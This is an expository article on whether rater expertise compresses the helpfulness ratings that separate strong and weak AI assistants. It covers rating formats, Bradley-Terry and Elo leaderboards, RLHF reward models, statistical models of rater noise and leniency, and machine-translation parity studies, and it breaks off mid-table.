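# Rater expertise and the narrowing of helpfulness ratings between strong and weak AI assistants

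## What helpfulness ratings are and who gives them

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. A helpfulness rating is one person's judgement of how much an assistant helped, or would help, with a request. Companies and researchers often use these ratings to compare finished assistants, and developers also use them to train new ones. Many raters know little about the subject of the answers they judge. A common worry is that these raters cannot tell strong assistance from weak, and so give similar ratings to assistants of unequal quality.

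### Two ways of asking

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril and a diuretic for high blood pressure asks two assistants whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Assistant A gives a long, warm reply. It says yes, ibuprofen works well for back pain, and tells him to take it with food, keep to the dose on the packet, and try some stretches. Assistant B says in two sentences that taking ibuprofen with those two medicines can injure the kidneys, and that he should try paracetamol first and check with a pharmacist. B's answer is better because the danger is real. Pharmacists know it well, but nothing in the wording of A's answer hints at it.

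In a Likert rating, a rater sees one of these answers alone and scores it on a short ordered scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple five-point version, where 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. A pharmacist might give A's answer a 1 and B's a 5. Someone who has never heard of the interaction might give both a 4, because the scale combines correctness and clarity in one number and this rater can judge only clarity.

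The researcher can also put the two answers side by side and ask which is better. This is a pairwise vote, and it often includes a button for a tie. As Lambert notes, practitioners also use "Likert scale" for a graded choice that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight grades, which leaves no middle position and so no ties. A graded choice is still a pairwise vote, but it also records how strong the preference is.

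A Likert rating can show that both answers are poor, but people use the scale differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A pairwise vote avoids that problem because the same person judges both answers at once, but the vote alone does not show how far apart they are. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 works by both methods. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from pairwise choices, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The experts made far more choices than ratings, but the advantage held when the number of judgements was equalised. The study used the ratings to place the ordered paintings on the 1 to 5 scale.

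The two methods often give different results for answers from a language model. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 1 to 7 ratings of single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. They turned the ratings into implied choices (a 5 beats a 4, two 5s are a tie), which differed from the direct choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where the ratings tied but the direct choice did not, so it overstates how often people contradicted themselves about which answer was better. Most of the disagreements were over answers that raters saw as close in quality.

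Bansal and colleagues also compared a basic model with an improved version, which generated several answers and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. The improved version's win rate against a common reference was 11.2 points higher than the basic model's when people chose between answers, but only 4 points higher when they rated one answer at a time. The method of asking can therefore shrink a gap by itself. A study that took ratings from lay people and choices between answers from specialists could find a smaller gap among the lay people even if knowledge made no difference.

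### From votes to a leaderboard

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes over scores because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. Arena instead gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, a number chosen so that differences between scores predict the votes as well as possible. If model X has score x and model Y has score y, the predicted chance that X wins is

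P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

In a sample of battles that Chiang and colleagues examined, for example, Arena users gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2% against Llama-2-13b, a much smaller model. The odds are 0.812 / 0.188, or about 4.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4.3 is about 1.46. If the formula were fitted to these two models alone, their scores would differ by about 1.46. With dozens of models, the computer fits all the scores together, so the win rate they predict for any one pair may be slightly off.

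Leaderboards usually print these scores in the style of Elo ratings, the points system from chess. On the chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or about 91%. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes Arena's conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and calls it purely cosmetic. Multiplying by 400 matches the chess scale only if the scores are base-10 logarithms. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so the right multiplier is 400 / ln 10, or about 174. GPT-4-Turbo's lead of 1.46 then becomes about 254 points. Multiplying by 400 would give 585 points, which would wrongly imply a 97% chance of winning on the chess scale.

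A lead in points shows how one-sided the voting was. If the same users had voted 60 to 40 for GPT-4-Turbo, its lead would have been about 70 points, even with both models unchanged.

### From votes to a trained assistant

Developers also use the same kind of vote to train assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of model answers, called preference data, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they have the assistant generate many answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

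The reward model normally rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, with answers in place of players. For each stored vote, training reduces the quantity

−log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

where P comes from the difference between the two scores. The quantity is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and it approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Even where raters have marked how strongly they prefer an answer, developers often keep only the winner for this step. Likert ratings can serve too: Bansal and colleagues rescaled their 1 to 7 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict the number itself.

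An early and influential example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank outputs for some 33,000 prompts. Contractors later preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. The researchers noted that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. If most of the raters in such a group would pick the friendly ibuprofen answer, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and the assistant learns to write them.

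Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Specialists presumably charge more than other human raters, which gives developers a reason to ask how much specialist knowledge adds.

### What counts as expertise

Anyone who builds a leaderboard or a training set from helpfulness ratings has to choose the raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) complains that researchers usually mention this choice in an appendix and then forget about it. Across studies that compare "experts" with other people, the word has at least four different meanings.

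- **Knowledge of the task.** The rater has learned the subject of the answer. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each with two judgements from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and *ResponseRank* (2025) gives its definition of an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. This sort of expertise belongs to a person and a question together. A pharmacist is an expert on the ibuprofen answers and probably not on database code.
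- **Experience with AI assistants.** The rater has used many of them and may have learned that a fluent answer can be false. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers with an interest in language models. Such people may be very practised at comparing chatbots and still know no pharmacology.
- **Training as a rater.** The person has passed a selection test, studied written instructions or judged thousands of answers, as professional data workers do. This should make the scores more consistent. It does not teach anyone which medicines are dangerous together.
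- **Time and tools for checking.** The rater has several minutes and a search engine, where an ordinary user may glance and click. A lay person who looked up the three medicines would probably find the warning, and a pharmacist in a hurry could miss it.

Studies often change more than one of these at once. To test the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had "experts", who were graduate students at Berkeley, judge a sample of the same battles again. The students had instructions to check the facts with outside sources such as a search engine, and they took three to five minutes over each comparison. If their verdicts differ from those of the original voters, the cause could be their education or the time they spent. Arena doesn't claim that its voters are experts in any of these senses. It invites everyone to vote because, according to its *FAQ*, good evaluation reflects "real-world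 diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

The worry about lay raters concerns expertise in the sense of task knowledge. To isolate it, a study would have to give expert and lay raters the same instructions, time and tools, and ideally choose people with similar experience of chatbots.

### A yardstick outside the ratings

To show that ratings make unequal assistants look alike, researchers need evidence from outside those ratings that the assistants are unequal. If lay raters give two assistants averages of 4.1 and 4.0, they may have missed a large difference, or there may have been almost none to find. Researchers usually use one of three separate measures of quality to establish that one assistant is strong and the other weak.

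Correctness is the simplest measure. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code, without relying on anyone's impression. Lambert also includes instructions that a program can verify, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. But many realistic requests have no answer that anyone can definitively mark right or wrong, which is partly why Chiang and colleagues built Arena. A correct answer can also be useless to the person who asked if it is too technical for them to follow.

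For questions without an answer key, specialists can count the errors in each answer, perhaps giving serious ones more weight. Assistant A's advice on ibuprofen would count as one serious error. An error count is easier to audit than an overall impression because the specialist has to identify each mistake, which a colleague can then check. But it still depends on expert judgement, so it is not a fully independent check when the ratings being tested also come from experts.

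The measure closest to the everyday meaning of "helpful" is the user's own performance. Researchers let people work with an assistant and then record whether, for example, a programmer's code runs or a man with a sore back follows advice to avoid ibuprofen. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the result depends on the user as well as the assistant, because people may ignore excellent advice.

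These measures can rank the same assistants differently, so any finding about raters depends on which measure the researchers chose. A rating that departs from that measure is not necessarily a mistake, because helpfulness includes tone and clarity, and a lay person may be a good judge of whether an explanation makes sense to other lay people.

Suppose experts and non-experts in a task see the same answers from two assistants under the same conditions, and one assistant is better by an independent measure. Ratings are compressed if the non-experts favour the same assistant as the experts, but by a smaller margin. People usually suspect that lack of expertise causes this compression. The ibuprofen example makes that plausible, but it is easy to construct examples that suggest the opposite.

 

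Invented, eye-catching examples like these prove little either way. A weak assistant may also write badly, so non-experts could see the full gap without checking any facts. Experts could also find serious faults in both assistants and score them closer together than non-experts do. Whether a lack of expertise narrows the gap, and by how much, is an empirical question.

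## Compression, noise, leniency and reversal

Non-experts' ratings can differ from experts' in several ways, and only some of them make a strong assistant and a weak one look alike. A simple model of how a person arrives at a Likert rating makes the differences precise:

rating = leniency + sensitivity × quality + noise

Quality is an outside measure of the answer, such as a specialist's count of errors, with zero set at a middling answer. Leniency is the score a rater gives a middling answer. Sensitivity is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one unit. Noise is everything else that moves the score, such as mood or a hasty reading, and it averages to zero over many ratings. The rater rounds the result to a whole number, and gives the top or bottom score if it falls outside the scale.

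Suppose the strong assistant's answers are half a unit better than middling and the weak assistant's half a unit worse. Experts rate them on a seven-point scale with a leniency of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, so their average ratings are 4.5 and 3.5. Noise gives their individual scores a standard deviation of 0.855 points around those averages. The table shows how other raters would score the same answers. The standardised gap (Cohen's d) is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation. The last column shows the share of pairwise votes that the strong assistant would win.

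| Raters | Strong | Weak | Mean gap | Standardised gap | Votes for strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 82% |
| One point more lenient | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 82% |
| Half as sensitive | 4.25 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 68% |
| Twice as noisy | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 68% |
| Half as sensitive and half as noisy | 4.25 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 82% |
| Sensitivity of −0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | −0.5 | −0.58 | 32% |

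These figures leave out rounding and the ends of the scale, which would change the mean gaps here by only a few hundredths of a point.

Lenient raters score both assistants a point higher, so the gap between them stays the same. Less sensitive raters show a smaller gap on every measure in the table, which is the simplest form of compression. People who say that lay people can't tell good help from bad usually have these less sensitive raters in mind.

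Raters who are less sensitive and less noisy may be using less of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call this habit centrality and give the example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. They warn that it can hide real differences in performance. But such a person may notice everything an expert notices, and in that case would vote exactly as an expert does. A small gap in average scores between assistants is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement until someone has checked how the same people vote.

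A rater with negative sensitivity shows reversal, giving lower scores as quality rises. People who like friendly answers would show it on any set of questions where, as with ibuprofen, the friendlier answer was the worse one. A group average can also hide reversal. If three quarters of lay raters judged exactly as experts do and the rest had a sensitivity of −1, the mean gap would be 0.5 and the strong assistant would win 66% of votes. A group in which everyone was half as sensitive as experts would produce almost the same figures, so a researcher has to look at individual raters to tell the two groups apart.

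### Why noise shrinks votes but not averages

Noise has very different effects on ratings and on votes. Write a for leniency, b for sensitivity and D for the difference in quality between the assistants. Over many ratings the noise averages out, so the strong assistant's mean score is a plus b times its quality, and the same goes for the weak one. Subtracting one from the other leaves

mean gap = b × D

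with neither leniency nor noise in it.

In a vote, the rater compares two noisy impressions and picks a winner before anything has averaged out. With the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(strong wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bD/s))

where s measures the noise. (The formula is exact if the noise in each impression follows a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.28 times s.) As s grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the win rate towards 50%. Sensitivity and noise enter only through the ratio b/s, so halving the one and doubling the other have exactly the same effect. No number of votes can show which has happened.

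For the experts in the table, bD/s is 1.5, and the strong assistant wins 82% of votes. Halving the ratio gives 0.75 and 68%, which on the Elo scale cuts a lead of about 261 points to 130. It also makes the difference harder to establish. The number of votes needed to show that a win rate p differs from 50%, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

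That comes to about 17 votes at 82% and 59 at 68%. Collecting more lay votes can make up for this, since they are cheap, but the extra votes only make the estimate of 68% more precise and don't bring it closer to 82%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, built the ratio into a leaderboard. They gave each voter a number, θ, and set the chance that model i beats model j to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(Ri − Rj))), where Ri and Rj are the models' scores. A voter with θ near zero chooses almost at random, and a voter with a negative θ tends to pick the model with the lower score. Doubling every model's score and halving every θ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so they require the θs to add up to 1. They suggest warning or excluding voters whose θ is negative or very low. This should catch careless voters, but θ measures agreement with the ranking produced by all the votes, so if most voters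 miss the same kind of error, a specialist who notices it gets a low θ.

Some voters may make no effort and choose at random. If a fifth of them do, a model that wins 88% of the careful votes wins 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%, or 80.4%, of all votes. Its lead falls from about 346 Elo points to 245. Smaller leads shrink less. For example, a model with 60% of the careful votes drops from 70 points to 56. At that rate of random voting, no model can win more than 90% of all votes or lead by more than about 382 points.

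Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones to see how the leaderboard would change. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places and another fell five. They could not estimate how many real voters vote at random. Such voters are also hard to identify, because honest people disagree too. Four computer science students, with set criteria and unlimited time, agreed very little about answers to open-ended questions.

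Likert ratings can separate noise from low sensitivity if people rate the same answers more than once. The scatter between a person's two scores for one answer measures noise, and the mean gap between the strong and weak assistants measures sensitivity. The raters in the table who are twice as noisy would show twice the scatter and twice the mean gap of those who are half as sensitive. However, people may remember their first score, and the method only works if a point means roughly the same thing to both groups. The distinction matters when deciding how to use lay ratings, because averaging a thousand of them recovers the experts' gap of 1.0 if the raters are noisy but still gives 0.5 if they are insensitive.

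### What noise does to effect sizes

Many studies report a standardised gap instead of a mean gap, and noise does shrink that. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote several researchers who believed that unreliable measures cause no trouble when the aim is to compare groups. They show why this is wrong. Random error leaves the raw difference between two averages unbiased but adds to the spread of the scores, so

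observed standardised gap = true standardised gap × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences and not from error.

In the earlier example, every answer from an assistant was equally good. In a more realistic example, each assistant's answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8, around averages that are still one unit apart. The true standardised gap is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If raters have a sensitivity of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the total standard deviation is √(0.64 + 0.36), which is 1. Reliability is 0.64 and the observed gap is 1.0. If the noise doubles, reliability drops to 0.31 and the observed gap to 0.69, although the averages are still one unit apart.

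Halving sensitivity would also give 0.69, so the standardised gap has the same weakness as a win rate. If a paper reports only effect sizes, readers cannot tell an insensitive panel from a noisy one. The number of ratings needed to detect the difference rises from 32 to 66 by Karvelis and Diaconescu's sample-size formula. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the same attenuation formula and points out that more participants can compensate for an unreliable measure. Adding participants restores the chance of detecting the gap but does not restore the gap's size.

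### The ends of the scale

Noise narrows the mean gap between two answers near the ends of the scale, but not in the middle. Suppose that on a five-point scale one answer deserves a 5 and another a 4. A rater without noise gives those scores. A rater whose noise has a standard deviation of one point sometimes gives the better answer a 4 or a 3 and can't offset those scores with a 6, so the answer's average falls to 4.62. The other answer's average falls only to 3.93, which narrows the gap from 1 point to 0.69.

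Leniency can also narrow the gap. A strict rater's impressions of two assistants might average 4 and 3, again with one point of noise. After the impressions are rounded and limited to the ends of the scale, the scores average 3.93 and 3.00, a gap of 0.93. A second rater has the same sensitivity and noise but is 1.5 points more generous, so the impressions average 5.5 and 4.5. The scores then average 4.82 and 4.32, a gap of only 0.50. The standardised gap falls less, from 0.96 to 0.77, because scores that bunch at the top also vary less.

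The generous rater gives a 5 to 84% of the strong assistant's answers and 50% of the weak assistant's. If the two scores vary independently, both answers get a 5 on about 42% of prompts. But in a pairwise vote, this rater would choose the strong assistant as often as the strict rater would. Non-experts who differ from experts only in being more lenient could therefore seem much less discerning on a five-point scale, and pairwise votes would remove that difference.

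This kind of bunching is common. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied 6,312 ratings of summaries that OpenAI had collected on seven-point scales. They found that most of the 15 trained raters rarely used the lower scores and tended to give 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart; we can't tell which from the scores alone. The problem also occurs outside AI. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales*, examined a seven-item questionnaire on children's confidence with digital devices. In one school grade, the scale provided 83% less information about children two standard deviations above average than about average children. In another grade, it provided 95% less.

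*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reports simulations in which ceilings generally made estimates of the difference between two groups more biased and less certain. Tests designed to show that two groups are equivalent also went wrong, a concern for anyone who wants to conclude that two assistants are equally helpful. But the presence of a ceiling doesn't by itself fully explain a missing difference. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a failed replication in psychology, which the original researcher blamed on a ceiling in the new ratings. Another researcher simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and found that the replication would still have had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Anyone who blames a ceiling for a missing gap between assistants can do the same calculation.

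### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers who want to know whether expertise changes the gap can have both groups rate the same answers, with every person rating both assistants. They then compare one gap with the other:

interaction = (experts' mean for strong − experts' mean for weak) − (non-experts' mean for strong − non-experts' mean for weak)

If experts give the strong and weak assistants average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, while non-experts give them 5.25 and 4.75, the experts' gap is 1.0 and the non-experts' gap is 0.5. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 0.5, so the non-experts' greater leniency cancels out. Away from the ends of the scale, a difference in leniency or noise alone gives an interaction of zero on average. Compression gives a positive interaction smaller than the experts' gap. If the interaction is larger than the experts' gap, non-experts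 prefer the weak assistant.

Skipping this step and testing each group separately can be misleading. With 30 votes from each of the groups discussed above, the experts' preference would be statistically significant about 97% of the time and the lay people's only about half the time. A researcher could easily report that experts see a difference and lay people don't, even though the lay people would choose the strong assistant 68% of the time.

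Having each person rate both assistants matters because people differ so much in leniency. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of one point across people. If 25 people rate one assistant and 25 others rate the second, leniency alone gives the difference between the averages a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/25), or 0.28 points, which is more than half of a 0.5-point gap. When the same people rate both, their leniency cancels out of the difference.

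The interaction can still mislead, because the points on a rating scale may not be evenly spaced. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revived a warning that the psychologist Geoff Loftus had published in 1978. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so whether there is an interaction depends on whether the change is measured in speed or time. The strict and generous raters' gaps of 0.93 and 0.50 likewise both come from a one-point difference in impressions.

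The interactions that survive any such change of unit are those whose lines cross on a graph, as Wagenmakers and colleagues explain. Reversal always qualifies. Compression qualifies if non-experts score the strong assistant lower than experts do and the weak one higher, because their gap then lies inside the experts' gap and stays smaller however one stretches the scale. If non-experts score both assistants higher, as in the example with 5.25 and 4.75, a scale that is cramped near the top could explain the whole interaction. This reasoning applies only if both groups use the scale in the same way, so it doesn't rule out centrality.

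Votes have a related problem, since win rates can't exceed 100%. Adding 0.5 to a model's Bradley-Terry score raises a 50% win rate to 62%, but a 92% win rate only to 95%. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* discusses the general case, in which two influences that add up on an unbounded scale seem to interact once a researcher converts them to probabilities. Log-odds or Elo points are therefore safer than percentages for comparing experts' and non-experts' votes.

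### Statistical models of raters

One remedy for Likert ratings is to stop treating the scores as evenly spaced measurements. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, and found that every article that analysed ordered scores treated them this way. They show that doing so can produce false differences, hide real ones and put two averages in the wrong order, and that the same errors affect interactions. This happens partly because an average score depends on the spread of people's impressions as well as on the typical impression. Averaging several questions doesn't solve the problem.

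Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, recommend cumulative link models instead. These models treat each score as the result of a hidden, continuous impression and estimate where the boundaries between scores lie, so the step from 4 to 5 can differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. A "mixed" version also allows for differences between raters. In a sample of 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found ten uses of such models, compared with 71 of analysis of variance, which averages the raw scores.

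Educational testing has its own tool for the job, the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners have long used to adjust for strict and lenient markers. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply to AI outputs,

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

Severity is leniency with the sign reversed. If the right-hand side is 0, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and if it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. Because the thresholds can differ from rater to rater, the model can also detect centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which appears as thresholds that lie far apart. To estimate all this, researchers need raters whose work overlaps. If one group scores only answers that no one else scores, researchers have little basis for deciding whether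 that group was harsh or its answers were bad.

The choice of raters, and how researchers adjust for them, can affect which model looks best. In the raw averages for OpenAI's summaries, the model T5 scored higher than the other language models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for the raters, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. The new ranking may not be correct, because many summaries had scores from only one person and the researchers fitted each system separately after finding that they could not estimate a version that included the system as a term.

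An interaction term can test directly whether particular raters treat particular assistants differently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used such terms to check whether language models rating hate speech treated some questions or target groups differently from human raters. It also fixed the scale from human ratings, then measured how strict each language model was on it. Researchers could likewise fix the quality of each answer from experts' ratings, then place non-experts on that scale.

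The standard Rasch model has one serious limitation here. As Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out, it treats all raters as equally consistent. It can correct for leniency, but it has no term for a rater whose scores barely respond to quality. More general item response models, the family to which the Rasch model belongs, add one by multiplying:

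log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = discrimination × (quality − difficulty)

Difficulty now includes the rater's severity and the threshold. Discrimination is again the ratio of sensitivity to noise, this time for ratings. An extra 1.5 units of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 4.5 when discrimination is 1, and by about 2.1 when it is 0.5.

Mignemi and colleagues estimate inconsistency separately, as the amount by which a rater's severity changes from one subject to the next, which they can do because each rater scores every subject on several items. In a study of AI assistants, the subject could be an assistant, or a single answer rated for accuracy, clarity and so on. Their model also lets discrimination change during a session, as raters learn or tire, and lets a score depend on what the rater judged just before. They caution that a small panel, such as five raters,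 makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the wider population of raters. Ratings from five pharmacists, for example, may be enough to describe those five very well but not pharmacists in general.

A cruder check is to fit the standard Rasch model to each group separately, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for human and machine ratings of summaries. The model fixes discrimination at 1, so weaker discrimination appears as a smaller spread in estimated quality. If two assistants are 1.5 units apart in the experts' fit and 0.75 in the non-experts', the non-experts discriminate about half as well.

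### Easy prompts

A small gap may come from the prompts rather than the raters. On an easy prompt both assistants may give good answers, and even a perfect judge would then see almost no gap. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on different topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the only judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on game programming in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The exact figures are uncertain because each topic had only 30 prompts, but with a single judge, a difference this large must come mostly from the prompts.

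Easy prompts also hide differences between raters. Suppose the two assistants are equally good on 70% of prompts and split the votes evenly there, while on the rest the strong one wins 82% of experts' votes and 68% of non-experts'. Overall, it wins 59.6% of experts' votes and 55.4% of non-experts'. The two groups differ by 14 points on the prompts where one assistant is better, but by only about four points overall. A researcher using this mix could conclude that expertise makes little difference, and might find the opposite with harder prompts.

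When the raters differ, the prompts often differ too. Visitors to a public leaderboard write their own questions, while a panel of specialists usually judges questions that specialists wrote. If the specialists report a larger gap between two assistants, the cause may be better judgment or harder questions. Having both groups rate the same answers separates these explanations, provided that enough of the prompts are hard.

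If the prompts differ and can no longer be changed, researchers can estimate their effect alongside that of the raters. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) does this for tasks in which people sort items into categories. It adds terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. A similar model for assistants could account for the fact that film recommendations produce near-ties whoever judges them, and would not lower its skill estimates for the people who happened to vote on them.

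## Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem before chat assistants were common. By 2018, translation systems were good enough that bilingual people with no training in translation sometimes scored their output as highly as human translations, and some developers announced "human parity". Other researchers then showed the same translations to professional translators. Those systems are now obsolete, but the studies are still among the most careful comparisons of expert and non-expert judges. Similar checks on chat assistants came later.

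### The parity claim in translation

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no significant difference between the system's scores and those of human translations. Bilingual crowd workers gave the scores. Parity defined this way is easier to reach if the judges overlook differences between translations.

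Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the evaluation with two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers who had no translation qualifications. For each Chinese sentence, the judges ranked three translations from best to worst, with ties allowed: Microsoft's human translation, the output of Microsoft's system and that of Google Translate. The team converted the rankings into TrueSkill scores, which work much like Bradley-Terry scores. The larger the gap between two scores, the more one-sided the judges' preference. These are the scores for the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese.

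| Translation | Professional translators | Bilingual researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The translators and the researchers ranked the translations in the same order, but the researchers saw smaller gaps. The human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the translators and 0.38 among the researchers, and it led Google's by 5.71 and 3.59 points respectively. Its lead over Microsoft's was statistically significant only among the translators, so the system met Microsoft's definition of human parity when the researchers judged it but not when the translators did.

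The gap between human and Microsoft translations shrank more than the larger gap between human and Google. If the researchers had simply been less sensitive or noisier across the board, both gaps would have shrunk in the same proportion. Their gap between human and Google was 63% of the translators', so their gap between human and Microsoft should have been 0.66 points. It was 0.38, or 37% of the translators'. Careless voting doesn't explain this either, because random votes shrink large leads proportionally more than small ones.

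The researchers' ratings showed 69% of the experts' gap between Google and Microsoft (3.21 points of 4.66) but 37% of the gap between Microsoft and the human translation. The two gaps probably involve different kinds of error. In one sentence that Toral and colleagues reproduce, Google left two people's names in Chinese characters in the middle of the English, which any reader would notice. The choice between Microsoft and the human translator more often depended on fine points of wording. Non-experts may notice the first kind of error fairly well and the second much less. A model such as am-ELO, which gives each voter a single number, cannot represent this difference in sensitivity. If this explanation is right, non-experts will see less and less of the remaining differences as systems stop making obvious mistakes.

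The figures are too uncertain to prove it. The 95% confidence intervals around the scores average about one point wide. If the scores are independent, the gap between two of them has a standard error of about 0.37, which is larger than the shortfall from 0.66 to 0.38. Even the difference between the gaps of 1.05 and 0.38 is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, compared with about four for the gaps of 5.71 and 3.59. So the study gives good evidence that these researchers compressed the large gap, but only weak evidence about the small one, which matters more for the parity claim. The intervals also don't account for how a different set of five judges would have voted.

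The translators often disagreed with each other, but less than the researchers did. On the 18 documents that all five judges completed, Cohen's kappa was 0.254 for the translators and 0.130 for the researchers. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On all 49 documents, the difference was smaller, with a kappa of 0.265 for the translators and 0.196 for the two researchers who finished. Both noise and low sensitivity reduce agreement, so a low kappa could come from either.

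The groups differed in native language as well as translation training. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English text, while one of the two translators was a native English speaker. The researchers' lower sensitivity may be partly due to the difficulty of noticing awkward phrasing in a second language.

Toral and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to leniency. They cite a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, in which crowd workers across 11 languages gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and made very few corrections when editing them. Leniency alone would not narrow a gap in rankings. The small number of corrections is more relevant, because it suggests the workers either missed the errors or did not care to fix them.

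When raters miss an error in a ranking task, they often rank the two outputs as equal. One human translation of a sentence about a library event in Los Angeles misspelled the city's name and left out the words "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version, but two of the three researchers called the two equally good. The researchers' tolerance helped the human translator here, but missed errors can narrow a gap in favor of either side, depending on who made them.

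The parity dispute concerned the test sentences as well as the choice of judges. About half of Microsoft's test sentences had begun as English text, which a person translated into Chinese before the system translated it back. Such text tends to be simpler, and on those sentences the five judges together found no significant difference between the human translation and Microsoft's. The team also reanalysed Microsoft's original crowd ratings and found that, on sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. This difference was significant when the team analysed those sentences separately, so the crowd workers had noticed a difference that was partly hidden in the results for the full test set.

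### Ratings on a common scale

Rankings and votes can't separate low sensitivity from noise, but average ratings can. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document visible. The passages came from a 2020 translation competition, with 1,418 translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each language pair had ten versions, including two or three by human translators. The table averages the scores the study reports for each version.

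| Translations | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
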